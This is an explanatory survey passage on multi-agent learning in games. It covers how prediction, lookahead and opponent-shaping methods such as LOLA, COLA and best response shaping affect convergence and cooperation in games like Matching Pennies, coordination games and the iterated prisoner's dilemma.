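x′ = x + h(y − hx) = (1 − h²)x + hy, and y′ = y − h(x + hy) = (1 − h²)y − hx.

The distance is now multiplied by √((1 − h²)² + h²) = √(1 − h² + h⁴). Each player's gradient in this game depends only on the opponent's number, so the trial step only serves to predict the opponent. Here extragradient is the same as lookahead with a prediction length equal to the step size.

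At h = 0.1, each plain step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1.005, while each extragradient step, which uses a trial step, multiplies it by 0.995. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran both methods for 200 steps from x = 1 and y = 1, a distance of 1.41 from the equilibrium. The distance grew to 3.83 with plain steps and shrank to 0.52 with extragradient.

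| Step size h | Factor per step, plain | Factor per step, with a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.901 |
| 0.7 | 1.221 | 0.866 |
| 1.0 | 1.414 | 1.000 |
| 1.2 | 1.562 | 1.278 |
| 1.5 | 1.803 | 1.953 |

The trial step works best at h ≈ 0.71. At h = 1 the term (1 − h²) vanishes, and the players make a quarter turn around the equilibrium at every step without ever getting closer to it. At h = 1.2 both methods diverge. With the trial step, this happens because the predicted reaction is so large that it carries each player past the equilibrium and out on the other side. Above h ≈ 1.41 the players diverge faster with the prediction than without it.

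### Where the damping comes from

The effect is easiest to see when the steps are so small that the players move continuously. Without prediction, x changes at the rate y, and y changes at the rate −x. The squared distance then changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle at a constant distance. Since y is the rate of change of x, the average of y from time 0 to time T is (x(T) − x(0))/T. This average shrinks in proportion to 1/T because x stays bounded. The average policies therefore converge even though the latest policies never do, as in fictitious play.

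With steps of a fixed size, the latest policy can move steadily away from equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán simulated Rock Paper Scissors with multiplicative weights, a rule that gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total payoff so far. One player started by choosing Rock 40% of the time. After 2,000 steps, that had fallen to about 14% and both players together were much further from equilibrium, although the average policy still converges. Payoffs can look flat while two players cycle together, so exploitability is a better diagnostic than payoff.

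Now let each player respond to the position that the opponent will reach after a short time g, the prediction length. The opponent's y moves at the rate −x, so its predicted value is y − g·x. Likewise, the predicted value of x is x + g·y. The players now move at the rates

dx/dt = y − g·x and dy/dt = −x − g·y.

The added terms, −g·x and −g·y, pull each number towards zero in proportion to its size. This damping, which plain gradient steps lack, makes the squared distance from (0, 0) fall at a rate of 2g times its current value.

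The damping comes from the players' opposed interests. When x is large, the y player wants to lower y, which weakens the x player's reason to raise x. A player who predicts this reaction holds back in advance. The damping term is the product of two sensitivities: how the x player's gradient responds to y (+1) and how the y player's gradient responds to x (−1). This product is negative when the players' interests are opposed. If they share a goal, it is positive and the same term pushes them outwards.

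The prediction length need not equal the step size. With a step of h and a prediction length of g, each step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √((1 − gh)² + h²), which is below 1 exactly when h < 2g/(1 + g²). For h = 0.1, this allows any g from about 0.05 to 19.95, so the prediction has to cover at least about half a step. The ideal length in this game is g = 1/h = 10, which cuts the distance to a tenth in a single step. Such a long forecast is possible here because x and y can be any numbers, but in a game with probabilities it would usually fall outside the range from 0 to 1. No prediction length works once h reaches 1, because 2g/(1 + g²) is never larger than 1.

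An accurate prediction may not look far enough ahead to stop the cycling. Suppose only the x player predicts, and g = h. The plain opponent does move to y − h·x, so the x player responds to its actual next position, as if the players were taking turns. They then circle indefinitely without spiralling in or out. To pull play inwards, the x player has to overestimate the opponent's move by setting g larger than h. If both players predict with g = h, each forecast is slightly wrong because the opponent also corrects its own step, but play converges for every h below 1.

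### Policy prediction with two actions each

Zhang and Lesser proved that policy prediction works in every two-player, two-action game, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first actions. The row player's gradient is a·q + c, where a measures how strongly the row player's preference between its actions depends on the column player. The column player's gradient is b·p + d. Responding to a predicted opponent adds g·a·b·p to the row player's rate of change and g·a·b·q to the column player's, plus constants. The product a·b takes the place of the −1 in the previous example.

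In Matching Pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a is 4 and b is −4. Without prediction, the players circle the equilibrium, where both mix evenly. With prediction and g = 0.01, the product of a and b gives a damping rate of 16 × 0.01 = 0.16. Each lap takes about 1.57 units of time and brings the players about 22% closer to equilibrium.

The proof works through the possible signs of a·b:

- If the product is negative, play spirals into the mixed equilibrium, or ends on the edge of the strategy space if no equilibrium has both players mixing.
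- If it is positive, the mixed equilibrium is a saddle. Almost every path leaves it and ends at a corner, where both players use pure strategies.
- If it is zero, the gradient of at least one player is constant. That player settles first and the other then adjusts to it.

In each case the latest strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point. With plain gradient ascent, only the average payoffs are guaranteed to converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and Lesser also state that the strategies still converge if one player predicts and the other uses plain gradient ascent. This fits the turn-taking calculation above, because their theorem assumes infinitely small steps and any positive prediction length is longer than such a step.

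The proof method does not extend to larger games because it depends on drawing every possible pattern of motion in a square. The theorem also requires a prediction short enough that it never reverses the sign of a player's gradient at a corner of the square. In Matching Pennies, this means g must be below 1/4. Zhang and Lesser warn that with longer predictions, players can come to rest at a point that is not an equilibrium, and their example is a game in which a·b is positive. In Matching Pennies, if the steps are infinitely small, a longer prediction just adds damping. Long predictions are harmful in a pure contest because the steps are finite.

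Because real learners rarely know the opponent's strategy and gradient, Zhang and Lesser also designed a practical version that observes only its own rewards. It estimates each action's value from those rewards and uses the estimates to compute its own gradient. It replaces the explicit forecast of the opponent's change with a damping term that lowers each action's probability, more strongly when that probability is high and when the gradient is large. In their experiments, it converged faster than three earlier algorithms and converged in more kinds of games than the proof covers.

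### Finite steps and larger games

Real learners take finite steps, and Song, Wang and Zhang (2019) extended policy prediction to this case in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*. Each agent forecasts the other's strategy by one gradient step of length g, moving the forecast to the nearest valid strategy if necessary. It then updates its own strategy against the forecast with step size h. If the forecasts predict movement but neither strategy moves, the agents shorten the prediction and try again, which prevents a long forecast from holding them at a point that is not an equilibrium. Song and colleagues prove that in two-player games of any size, if the method converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

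They also prove that the latest strategies converge in every two-player game where each player has two actions, in games with more actions that they call positive semi-definite, and in some games where only one player is limited to two actions. The positive semi-definite class includes all zero-sum games and is hardly any larger. Its defining inequality compares four pairs of strategies, and swapping two of the strategies reverses it. The inequality must hold in both directions, so it is always an equality. The class therefore consists of the games in which the two payoffs add up to a term that depends only on the row player's action plus a term that depends only on the column player's. These are zero-sum games with extra payments that do not change either player's incentives.

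Their main condition is that both h and g stay below 1 divided by the sum of the two players' payoff ranges. In Matching Pennies each player's payoffs span 2, so the limit is 1/4. Multiplying this by the sensitivity of 4 gives h = 1 in the xy game, the step size at which extragradient stops converging. The condition therefore cannot be loosened when the step and the prediction have the same length.

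When the prediction and step lengths differ, the theorem's published conditions don't guarantee convergence, because they set no lower limit on the prediction length. In Matching Pennies, a step of 0.2 and a prediction length of 0.01 meet all the conditions, but near the equilibrium the agents' distance from it grows by about 26% per step because the prediction is far too short to offset the step. The theorem holds when the two lengths are equal, as in extragradient. Song and colleagues also state that the method converges when only one agent uses it and the other follows plain gradient ascent. This is false in Matching Pennies with equal lengths, where the agents circle near the equilibrium without getting closer to it, as they do with turn-taking. A designer can still usefully choose the two lengths separately, provided that the prediction is long enough for the step.

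### Predicting from memory

Shamma and Arslan extrapolate from the opponent's actions instead of simulating its gradient step. In their derivative-action fictitious play, a player estimates how fast the opponent's average strategy is changing, multiplies this rate by a prediction length and adds the result to the average before responding.

In continuous time, the average m moves towards the opponent's current strategy s at rate s − m. With a prediction length of 1, the forecast is m + (s − m) = s. Adding the rate of change exactly cancels the lag from averaging, so the player responds to the opponent's current strategy. If both players do this perfectly, their current strategies are always best responses to each other and so form an equilibrium.

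This argument requires best responses to change smoothly. An ordinary best response jumps from one pure action to another when the opponent's strategy crosses a threshold, so two players who use it in Rock Paper Scissors could never stay at the mixed equilibrium. Shamma and Arslan therefore add a bonus to each player's payoff in proportion to the entropy of its strategy, a measure of randomness that is highest for an even mixture. With any positive bonus, each opponent strategy has exactly one best response, which changes gradually as the opponent's strategy does. The drawback is that play converges to an equilibrium of the game with the bonus, which is near a Nash equilibrium of the original game if the bonus is small.

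No player can measure a rate of change perfectly. In practice, players can estimate it by comparing the average with a second copy that lags slightly behind. With this estimate, they no longer solve for the equilibrium immediately, and whether they reach it depends on the game.

Optimistic gradient methods apply the same idea to gradients. The trial step in extragradient doubles the work, since each player computes two gradients per step. An optimistic learner reuses its previous gradient instead. It assumes that the latest change in its gradient will continue, so in the xy game the x player moves to

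x(t+1) = x(t) + h·[2y(t) − y(t−1)],

and the y player moves to y(t+1) = y(t) − h·[2x(t) − x(t−1)]. The rule counts the latest gradient twice and subtracts the one before, much as optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest move twice. Predictive regret methods, which come up later, use the same kind of guess. A player needs to store only one old gradient.

Solving these equations shows that for small steps, the distance eventually shrinks by a factor of √((1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2) per step. At h = 0.1 this is 0.995, the same as extragradient to three decimals, for half the gradient computations. At h = 0.5 the factor is 0.71, better than extragradient achieves at any step size. But the optimistic method diverges above h = 1/√3, or about 0.58, while extragradient works up to h = 1, because the gradient from the last step goes out of date faster than one computed at a new trial step.

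Garrido-Merchán's survey of learning rules lists extragradient and optimism as methods whose latest policies converge in zero-sum games and, more broadly, in monotone games. In a monotone game, infinitely small gradient steps by all players can rotate them around an equilibrium but never push them away from it. For fictitious play and multiplicative weights, the survey lists guarantees only for the average policy.

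### What memory can and cannot reach

Optimistic learners and Shamma and Arslan's players use uncoupled rules, which do not depend on the other players' payoffs. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell built a game with a single mixed equilibrium that a broad class of uncoupled rules could not reach, but Shamma and Arslan's method reached it. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, attribute the difference to memory. The rules that failed tracked only the player's current strategy. Higher-order rules like Shamma and Arslan's also store other quantities, such as a lagged copy of past payoffs, from which the player can estimate a trend.

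Toonsi and Shamma use replicator dynamics to show why memory matters. Under this rule, the probability of an action grows when it earns more than the player's average. Near an equilibrium where every player mixes over all its actions, any small disturbance combines basic patterns of motion, each with its own growth rate. Under ordinary replicator dynamics these rates add up to zero, so if one pattern dies out, another must grow, and the players cannot reliably settle. With an added term based on payoff trends, the rates need not add up to zero.

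With the right memory, players can provably reach any such equilibrium if it is isolated and meets a mild regularity condition that almost all games satisfy. Their latest strategies converge to the equilibrium, and still do so after small changes in the payoffs. The result also holds, with positive probability, for players who see only the payoff of the action they took. But convergence is guaranteed only from starting points close to the equilibrium. The rule may also have to be designed for the game, which somewhat undercuts the point of an uncoupled rule.

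No single rule works in every game. Toonsi and Shamma prove this with two four-player games that use the same payoff tables but connect the players differently. In one, each player's payoff depends on the next player around a ring. In the other, the players form two separate pairs. A higher-order rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one game is unstable at that of the other. In each game, the growth rates of deviations from equilibrium are the solutions of a polynomial equation, and the deviations all die out only if every coefficient is positive. Changing the connections reverses the sign of the constant term, so a rule can be stable in at most one of the games. In their example with four actions per player, a version of replicator dynamics with prediction converges to the even mixture on the ring but not in the pairs.

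They also ask which equilibria players can reach with a sensible rule, meaning one that leads a player to a best response if the opponent settles on a fixed strategy. Adding memory to a rule preserves this property as long as the stored quantities stay bounded when the inputs are constant. In games with two players and two actions each, such stable memory is enough to reach the mixed equilibrium if a·b is negative, as in a contest, but not if it is positive, as in a coordination game.

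Looking one step ahead helps when players rotate, because the trend points sideways and responding to it turns each player inwards a little early. It fails when they drift straight outwards, because each player predicts that its opponent will go further the same way, and responding to that prediction speeds up the drift.

Players can converge to the mixed equilibrium of a two-action coordination game only if at least one of them has unstable memory. Toonsi and Shamma simulated a game that pays 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise, giving the first player a rule with unstable memory and the second a rule with stable memory. Both players started by choosing the first action 75% of the time, and they converged to an even mixture. But when the first player's rule was tested alone against a constant payoff of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, it learned to play the second action.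 Ruling out such memory loses little in this game, because the even mixture is a poor outcome in which the players match only half the time.

Knowing that a game rewards coordination, however, isn't enough to tell whether prediction will help. In a coordination-like game with three actions per player, Toonsi and Shamma found that the unstable patterns around the fully mixed equilibrium rotate as well as grow. Gradient learners that predict can reach that equilibrium, but only from a small region around it. In general, stable memory works roughly when the number of patterns that grow without rotating is even, including zero.

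### How far ahead, and how far back

A different family of methods is also called lookahead. Its best-known form is an optimiser that Michael Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for ordinary neural-network training. In a game, both players take k plain gradient steps together, then go back to their starting point and move only a fraction w of the way to where they ended up. Neither player forecasts the opponent separately, but the limits of the horizon k and the fraction w show what goes wrong when a learner looks too far ahead.

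In the xy game, plain steps carry the players in an arc around the equilibrium and slightly outwards. The straight line from the start of the arc to its end passes inside the circle they started on. If the players stop partway along this line, they land closer to the equilibrium than they started, but if they go nearly all the way, they land outside the circle.

Sanyal and Chavdarova (2025), in *Understanding Lookahead Dynamics Through Laplace Transform*, derived the limit w < (k − 1)/k for games of this type. The players must go less than halfway for k = 2 and less than 80% of the way for k = 5. Their simulations confirmed that the limit is tight in purely rotating games, where exceeding it led to divergence. In games that also penalise each player for extreme choices, the method sometimes converged even beyond the limit, because the penalties add damping.

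This limit is exact only for very small steps. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2026) added a limit on the step size. It is a threshold, computed from k and w, for the step size multiplied by the largest rate at which the players' gradients can change. Below the threshold, a round of the method never moves the players further from equilibrium in any monotone game with that rate. Above it, a round does so in at least one game of the xy type. For k = 2 the threshold is √(2/w − 4). Going 40% of the way (w = 0.4) allows a product of up to 1, going a quarter of the way allows up to 2, and going halfway or more allows no step at all.

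The horizon has to suit the speed of rotation. In the xy game with h = 0.1, a full lap takes about 63 plain steps:

- With k = 10 and w = 0.5, one round cuts the distance by about 10%. Extragradient cuts it by about 2.5% for the same number of gradient computations.
- With k = 31, the players end up on the opposite side of the equilibrium. Going 46% of the way back across leaves them at about 3% of their original distance.
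- With k = 63, they return to almost the same direction from the equilibrium but 37% further out. Moving any fraction of the way towards that point takes them away from the equilibrium, even though w < 62/63 satisfies the first limit.

Games with many actions can rotate at several speeds at once, so a horizon that is ideal for one rotation may span a full cycle of another. Sanyal and colleagues propose choosing k and w at the start of training from an estimate of the rotation and keeping them fixed. On their test games, this method outperformed the standard version even after they tuned the standard version with a large random search. They prove that the standard version's latest policies converge whenever both limits hold, but the 1/T rate they prove after T rounds applies only to the average of the policies.

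## What happens when the agents share a goal or try to steer each other?

When two agents have opposed interests, prediction makes each hold back before it overshoots, and the cycle between them dies down. Two agents with the same goal gain nothing by holding back, because they need to move towards each other. In *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation*, Bighashdel and colleagues calculate the harm prediction does in the two-action coordination game, where both agents receive a reward α if their actions match and a penalty k if they do not.

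### Two agents that want to match

Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose the first action, and let g = α − k be the cost of a mismatch compared with a match. The payoff that both agents receive is 2g·pq − g(p + q) + α on average. Write u = p − 1/2 and v = q − 1/2 for how far each agent leans towards the first action. With very small steps, plain gradient learners move at the rates

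du/dt = 2g·v and dv/dt = 2g·u.

Each agent moves in the direction the other leans. The sum u + v grows exponentially at rate 2g, so any shared lean gets stronger. The difference u − v, which measures their disagreement, decays at the same rate. The system's eigenvalues are therefore 2g and −2g. Unless u + v starts at exactly zero, the agents end up on the same action.

A lookahead agent predicts that the other will move from v to v + η·2g·u, where η is the prediction length. Its own rate of change becomes

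du/dt = 2g·v + 4ηg²·u.

The new term pushes each agent further in the direction it already leans. It adds 4ηg² to both eigenvalues, so disagreement dies out more slowly or grows. LOLA, the shaping method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, adds another 4ηg². The table shows an example with α = 1, k = −4 and η = 0.08, which gives g = 5.

| Learner | Growth rate of disagreement | Value in the example | Risk of miscoordination |
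|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −2g | −10 | never |
| Lookahead | 4ηg² − 2g | −2 | if g > 1/(2η) = 6.25 |
| LOLA | 8ηg² − 2g | +6 | if g > 1/(4η) = 3.125 |

A positive value means that some starting points end in miscoordination. In the example, this happens only with LOLA. Suppose one agent starts by choosing the first action 90% of the time and the other 15% of the time. Plain learners and lookahead learners both end up always choosing the first action, and each agent earns 1. With two LOLA agents, one ends up always choosing the first action and the other always choosing the second, and each earns −4. This outcome is not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain 5 by switching alone.

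A heavier penalty makes prediction riskier. If k falls to −6, lookahead's value rises to about +1.7, so lookahead is at risk too. Its limit, η < 1/(2g), is the same as in Zhang and Lesser's convergence theorem for this game. A designer can therefore keep lookahead safe by shortening the prediction, but needs to know roughly how large the mismatch penalty is.

### Why two corrections cancel, and how a leader helps

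The agents fail to coordinate because each expects the other to switch actions and so keeps its own. If only one of them waited, the other would switch and their actions would match, but when both wait, they stay mismatched. Shaping makes this worse because each agent also leans further towards its own action to get the other to switch.

Bighashdel and colleagues conclude that agents with a common goal should tell each other how they reason. Self-interested agents may have good grounds to hide this, but partners do not. Their remedy, hierarchical learning anticipation, places the agents in a fixed, randomly chosen order. With two agents, it works as follows:

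1. The leader assumes that the follower will take one plain gradient step, and computes a LOLA update that tries to steer this step.
2. The follower receives the leader's planned new policy and responds to it with a lookahead update. It does not try to steer the leader.
3. Both agents then move.

The product of the two eigenvalues is now −4g² for every prediction length, so one is always negative. In the example they are about 27.6 and −3.6. At the mismatch where two LOLA agents get stuck, the leader keeps its action and the follower switches to match it.

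This proves that the hierarchy avoids the harm, but plain learners avoid it too. Bighashdel and colleagues looked for a gain over plain learning in a game with three actions. Both agents earn 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if they both choose the second. They receive the penalty k if one chooses the first and the other the third, and every other combination gives 0. The second action is safe but has a low payoff. It becomes the best response to a partner who chooses all three actions with equal probability once k falls below −8.

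Each method was run 500 times from random starting policies for a range of penalties. Lookahead and LOLA agents miscoordinated when the penalty was large. Plain learners settled on the safe action more often as the penalty grew. The hierarchical agents always reached the highest reward at every penalty. Prediction can therefore help partners if they agree on who predicts whom. The evidence comes only from small games in which agents know each other's exact policies and can compute exact first and second derivatives.

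### Steering the opponent's next step

Many interactions mix shared and opposed interests. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* uses, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

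In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, forms an equilibrium with itself in which both players receive −1 per round. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, but it is worse for both players. Plain gradient learners nearly always reach it, because they start from policies that hardly react to the opponent, and defecting against such policies brings a higher reward.

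LOLA tries to change what the opponent learns. The agent takes its own return V₁ at the point the opponent will have reached after one plain gradient step, Δθ₂ = η·∂V₂/∂θ₂, and works out how this return depends on its own parameters θ₁. The result has three parts:

- ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the ordinary gradient;
- (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂)·Δθ₂, the lookahead correction;
- (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁)·(∂V₁/∂θ₂), the shaping term, which measures how the agent's own change would bend the opponent's step, multiplied by how much that bend is worth to the agent.

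The original LOLA rule left out the lookahead term, while most later versions, including the one in the coordination analysis above, keep it. In that coordination game the lookahead and shaping terms are equal, so the original rule would behave exactly like lookahead.

The shaping term explains how reciprocity can arise from self-interest. Suppose an agent becomes a little more likely to cooperate after the opponent has cooperated. This may reduce the agent's return now, but it makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent, whose next gradient step then moves towards cooperating. That step benefits the agent, and the shaping term accounts for the agent's influence on it. Lookahead ignores this influence. In the experiments in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018), lookahead agents mostly defected.

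*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports 50 training runs for each pairing. With exact gradients, LOLA agents played consistently with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and received an average reward of −1.06 per round, while plain learners played that way 20.8% of the time and received −1.98. When LOLA agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, their figures were 66.4% and −1.17. In repeated Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game where the shaping term also damps the cycle, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, and plain learners with exact gradients never did.

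The paper also pairs different kinds of learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent, not a plain learner. The table shows the average reward per round for the agent named in each row.

| Agent | Against a plain learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
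| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

A plain learner gains by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent is another plain learner or a LOLA agent, but a LOLA agent gains nothing by switching to second-order LOLA. Second-order LOLA also does worse than LOLA against a plain learner, which it wrongly assumes is using LOLA.

LOLA works less well when an agent has to estimate the opponent's parameters from its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues measured the difference in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Plain learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

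### Two shapers on a tandem

LOLA's forecast assumes that the opponent is a plain learner who will react to the agent's change. Two LOLA agents who train together break this assumption, and Letcher and colleagues built a game in which both suffer for it. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions, and press the pedals with forces x and y. They want to avoid pushing against each other, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which each wants to keep low, are

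L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both gradients are zero whenever x + y = 1, and the two losses sum to zero at all these points. Plain learners and lookahead learners can settle there, but LOLA riders cannot, because each predicts that pedalling slightly harder will make the other ease off and so lower its own loss. Both therefore pedal harder, and neither eases off enough for the other to benefit. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

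If the step size and the prediction length are both h, two LOLA riders come to rest at

x + y = (1 − 2h)/(1 − 4h),

which is above 1 for every h below 1/4. At h = 0.1 the total is 4/3, and the average loss is (4/3)² − 4/3 = 4/9. Letcher and colleagues measured the same average of 4/9 over 300 training runs. A smaller h brings the riders closer to x + y = 1 but slows learning, and at h = 1/4 or above they never come to rest.

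Shaping works as its designers intended when only one rider uses it. At h = 0.1 against a plain learner, the riders' total settles at 1.125, while the shaper's force rises by 0.025 per step and the plain learner's falls by the same amount. The shaper correctly predicts how its partner reacts, and its loss keeps falling at the partner's expense. The same update hurts both riders when both use it.

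### Fading the shaping term out

Stable opponent shaping, Letcher and colleagues' remedy, blends lookahead with LOLA. Each agent makes the lookahead update and adds the shaping term multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. With p = 0 the update is pure lookahead, and with p = 1 it is LOLA. Two rules set p afresh at every step:

1. If the shaping term points against the lookahead update, the agent shrinks p until the combined update still points broadly the same way as lookahead. This stops the agents from coming to rest at a false resting point, as the LOLA riders do.
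2. If the players' ordinary gradients are nearly zero, the agent sets p to at most the square of their combined length. Near a true resting point, shaping then fades away faster than the gradients do.

The guarantee concerns stable fixed points, where every player's gradient is zero and small gradient steps do not push the players away. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, lookahead and stable opponent shaping both converge to such a point if they start near it, in any game with smooth losses and any number of players. From random starting points, both methods almost surely avoid converging to saddles, where some directions lead away. If stable opponent shaping converges, it converges to a point where all gradients are zero. The tandem game shows that LOLA has no comparable guarantee.

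In the tandem game, stable opponent shaping avoided the harm caused by shaping and reached an average loss of 0. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it kept the benefit of shaping. It mostly played tit-for-tat, and its final policies and losses were almost identical to LOLA's.

The theorem is local, so it does not determine which resting point the agents will find or guarantee that they will find one from a distant start. It also does not rule out miscoordination when the prediction is long. In the coordination game, lookahead agents with too long a prediction avoid the saddle where both agents mix evenly, but some then move to a mismatched corner. Their gradients there are not zero, but the agents stay because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1.

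### Correct assumptions do not cure it

One explanation for the riders' trouble was that each LOLA agent treats the other as a plain learner when it is also a shaper. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by constructing shapers whose assumptions about each other are correct.

The obvious construction goes up one order at a time, so second-order LOLA assumes a LOLA opponent, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order one, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's step. They do not always converge. In the tandem game with h = 1 and the riders at x + y = 1, a plain learner does not move, a LOLA agent takes a step of 4, a second-order agent 12 and a third-order agent 28.

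COLA, or consistent LOLA, needs no derivatives above second order. It trains two neural networks, one per agent, to output updates f₁ and f₂ such that f₁ is the shaping update against an opponent who moves by f₂, and vice versa.

Making the riders' updates consistent did not solve the problem. Willi and colleagues prove that at h = 1 there is a consistent pair of updates that preserves none of the points with x + y = 1. For any h, no consistent pair of linear updates preserves more than one of them. The consistency equations can also be solved by hand for two riders who use the same linear update. At h = 0.1, the solution that converges does so at x + y ≈ 1.17, with an average loss of 0.2. This is less than half of LOLA's 4/9, but above the 0 that lookahead riders reach. Each rider now correctly predicts the size of the other's step, but still expects the other to give way if it pushes harder,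 even though they move simultaneously and cannot react to each other's push in time.

Consistency did make shaping more robust to long predictions. In the xy game from the previous section, LOLA and stable opponent shaping diverge for every h above 1, while every linear consistent update converges for any h, and faster as h grows. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods that Willi and colleagues tried ended in defection when the prediction length was 0.03. At a length of 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff, while higher-order LOLA diverged. The riders' problem therefore comes from mutual shaping itself, and better forecasts can reduce it but not remove it.

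### Opponents who respond fully

A LOLA agent looks ahead by one of its opponent's learning steps, or by a few in later versions, but a real opponent can keep training well beyond that. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested fixed shapers against an opponent that finds a nearly full best response to them. The shapers were trained with proximal LOLA, a refinement that works with larger neural networks, and played a 50-step Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid. The opponent chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game against the shaper and picks the most promising move.

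The search opponent earned more by taking some of the proximal LOLA agents' coins than it would have by always cooperating. The agents had learned to deter an opponent that improves by a few gradient steps, but the search opponent was a stronger optimiser and could still exploit them.

Best response shaping trains the agent against a stand-in for the full best response. The stand-in, which Aghajohari and colleagues call the detective, is a neural network that takes the agent's policy into account when it chooses its moves:

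1. Before each move, the detective tries every possible action in simulation and then plays randomly for a few steps against the agent. The returns show how the agent would react, for example whether it would retaliate.
2. The detective trains to maximise its own return against the current agent and earlier versions of it, with some noise added to their parameters for variety.
3. The agent trains to maximise its return against the detective. Its gradient includes a term for how a change in its own policy would change the detective's moves.
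4. The agent also plays against a copy of itself and updates both sides together. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games this is equivalent to sharing rewards with the copy.

The search opponent always cooperated with the agents trained by best response shaping. Two copies of such an agent earned 0.33 each, close to the 0.34 that two agents earn by always cooperating, while two proximal LOLA agents earned 0.23. Against an opponent that always defects, the proximal LOLA agents lost less (−0.03 compared with −0.11). Both kinds do punish defection, since an agent that never retaliates earns −0.31. The difference is that the search found no profitable way around the best response shaping agents' punishment.

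Best response shaping needed self-play to produce cooperation. Without it, agents in a six-round prisoner's dilemma learned to defect first and then copy the opponent, and agents in the Coin Game learned to extort. An extorting agent cooperates just often enough that a rational opponent does best by always cooperating, and it keeps the larger share of the gains. Two such agents do not cooperate with each other. The cooperation in best response shaping therefore comes partly from the built-in reward sharing, not only from a better forecast. The method covers only two players, and it needs a detective that has trained against a varied enough set of agents.

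### Learning to shape from experience

An agent can also learn from experience how its opponents learn, without explicitly forecasting their policies. In model-free opponent shaping, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, each full game is one step of a longer game, and the opponent updates its policy between games. The shaping agent maximises its total reward over many games, so it can plan over many of the opponent's updates. It needs neither derivatives nor a model of the opponent.

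The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how a model-free shaper exploited both plain learners and LOLA agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Even against one opponent that could see the shaper's next policy and had enough gradient steps to find a nearly optimal response, the shaper averaged −0.71 through extortion, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation. It cooperated with copies of itself only under a training schedule in which the opponent began as a plain learner and gradually became another shaper.

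Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why that schedule matters. In their analysis of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper trained against plain learners learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting. If two extorters then train against each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. In a group with both plain learners and shapers, every shaper trains against both kinds of opponent at once, and the group reaches cooperation reliably. A group of shapers alone stays stuck in mutual defection, because no agent sees an opponent learn from one game to the next, and so none discovers that its behaviour can change what others learn.

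This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a plain learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the opponent, which is also a shaper, so the agent learns both lessons. After many steps, the simulated learner no longer resembles the opponent, and the agent trains only against a plain learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents with few simulated steps cooperated, while agents with many steps earned little. A policy trained with 20 simulated steps did extort a new plain learner, which shows that two such agents fail because each tries to extort the other. Adding an ordinary gradient against the real opponent improved their results.

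Co-agent learning-aware policy gradients, a practical shaping method, estimate the shaping gradient from sampled games without second derivatives. Plain learners usually update on a batch of B games played in parallel, so a single action changes the opponent's update by only about 1/B. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the reward from the current game and missed this small effect. The new method credits each action with the average future reward across the whole batch after the opponent's update, and adds up the small effects instead of averaging them away. In mixed groups playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, shapers trained this way cooperated with each other, while groups trained with the same neural network but the rule from model-free opponent shaping fell into defection.

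Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the split between plain learners and shapers. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each action based on the full history of the game. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with random fixed policies, without knowing which it faces. To do well against the fixed opponents, an agent has to work out the opponent's policy during the game and switch to a best response. This makes it vulnerable to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion again leads to cooperation.

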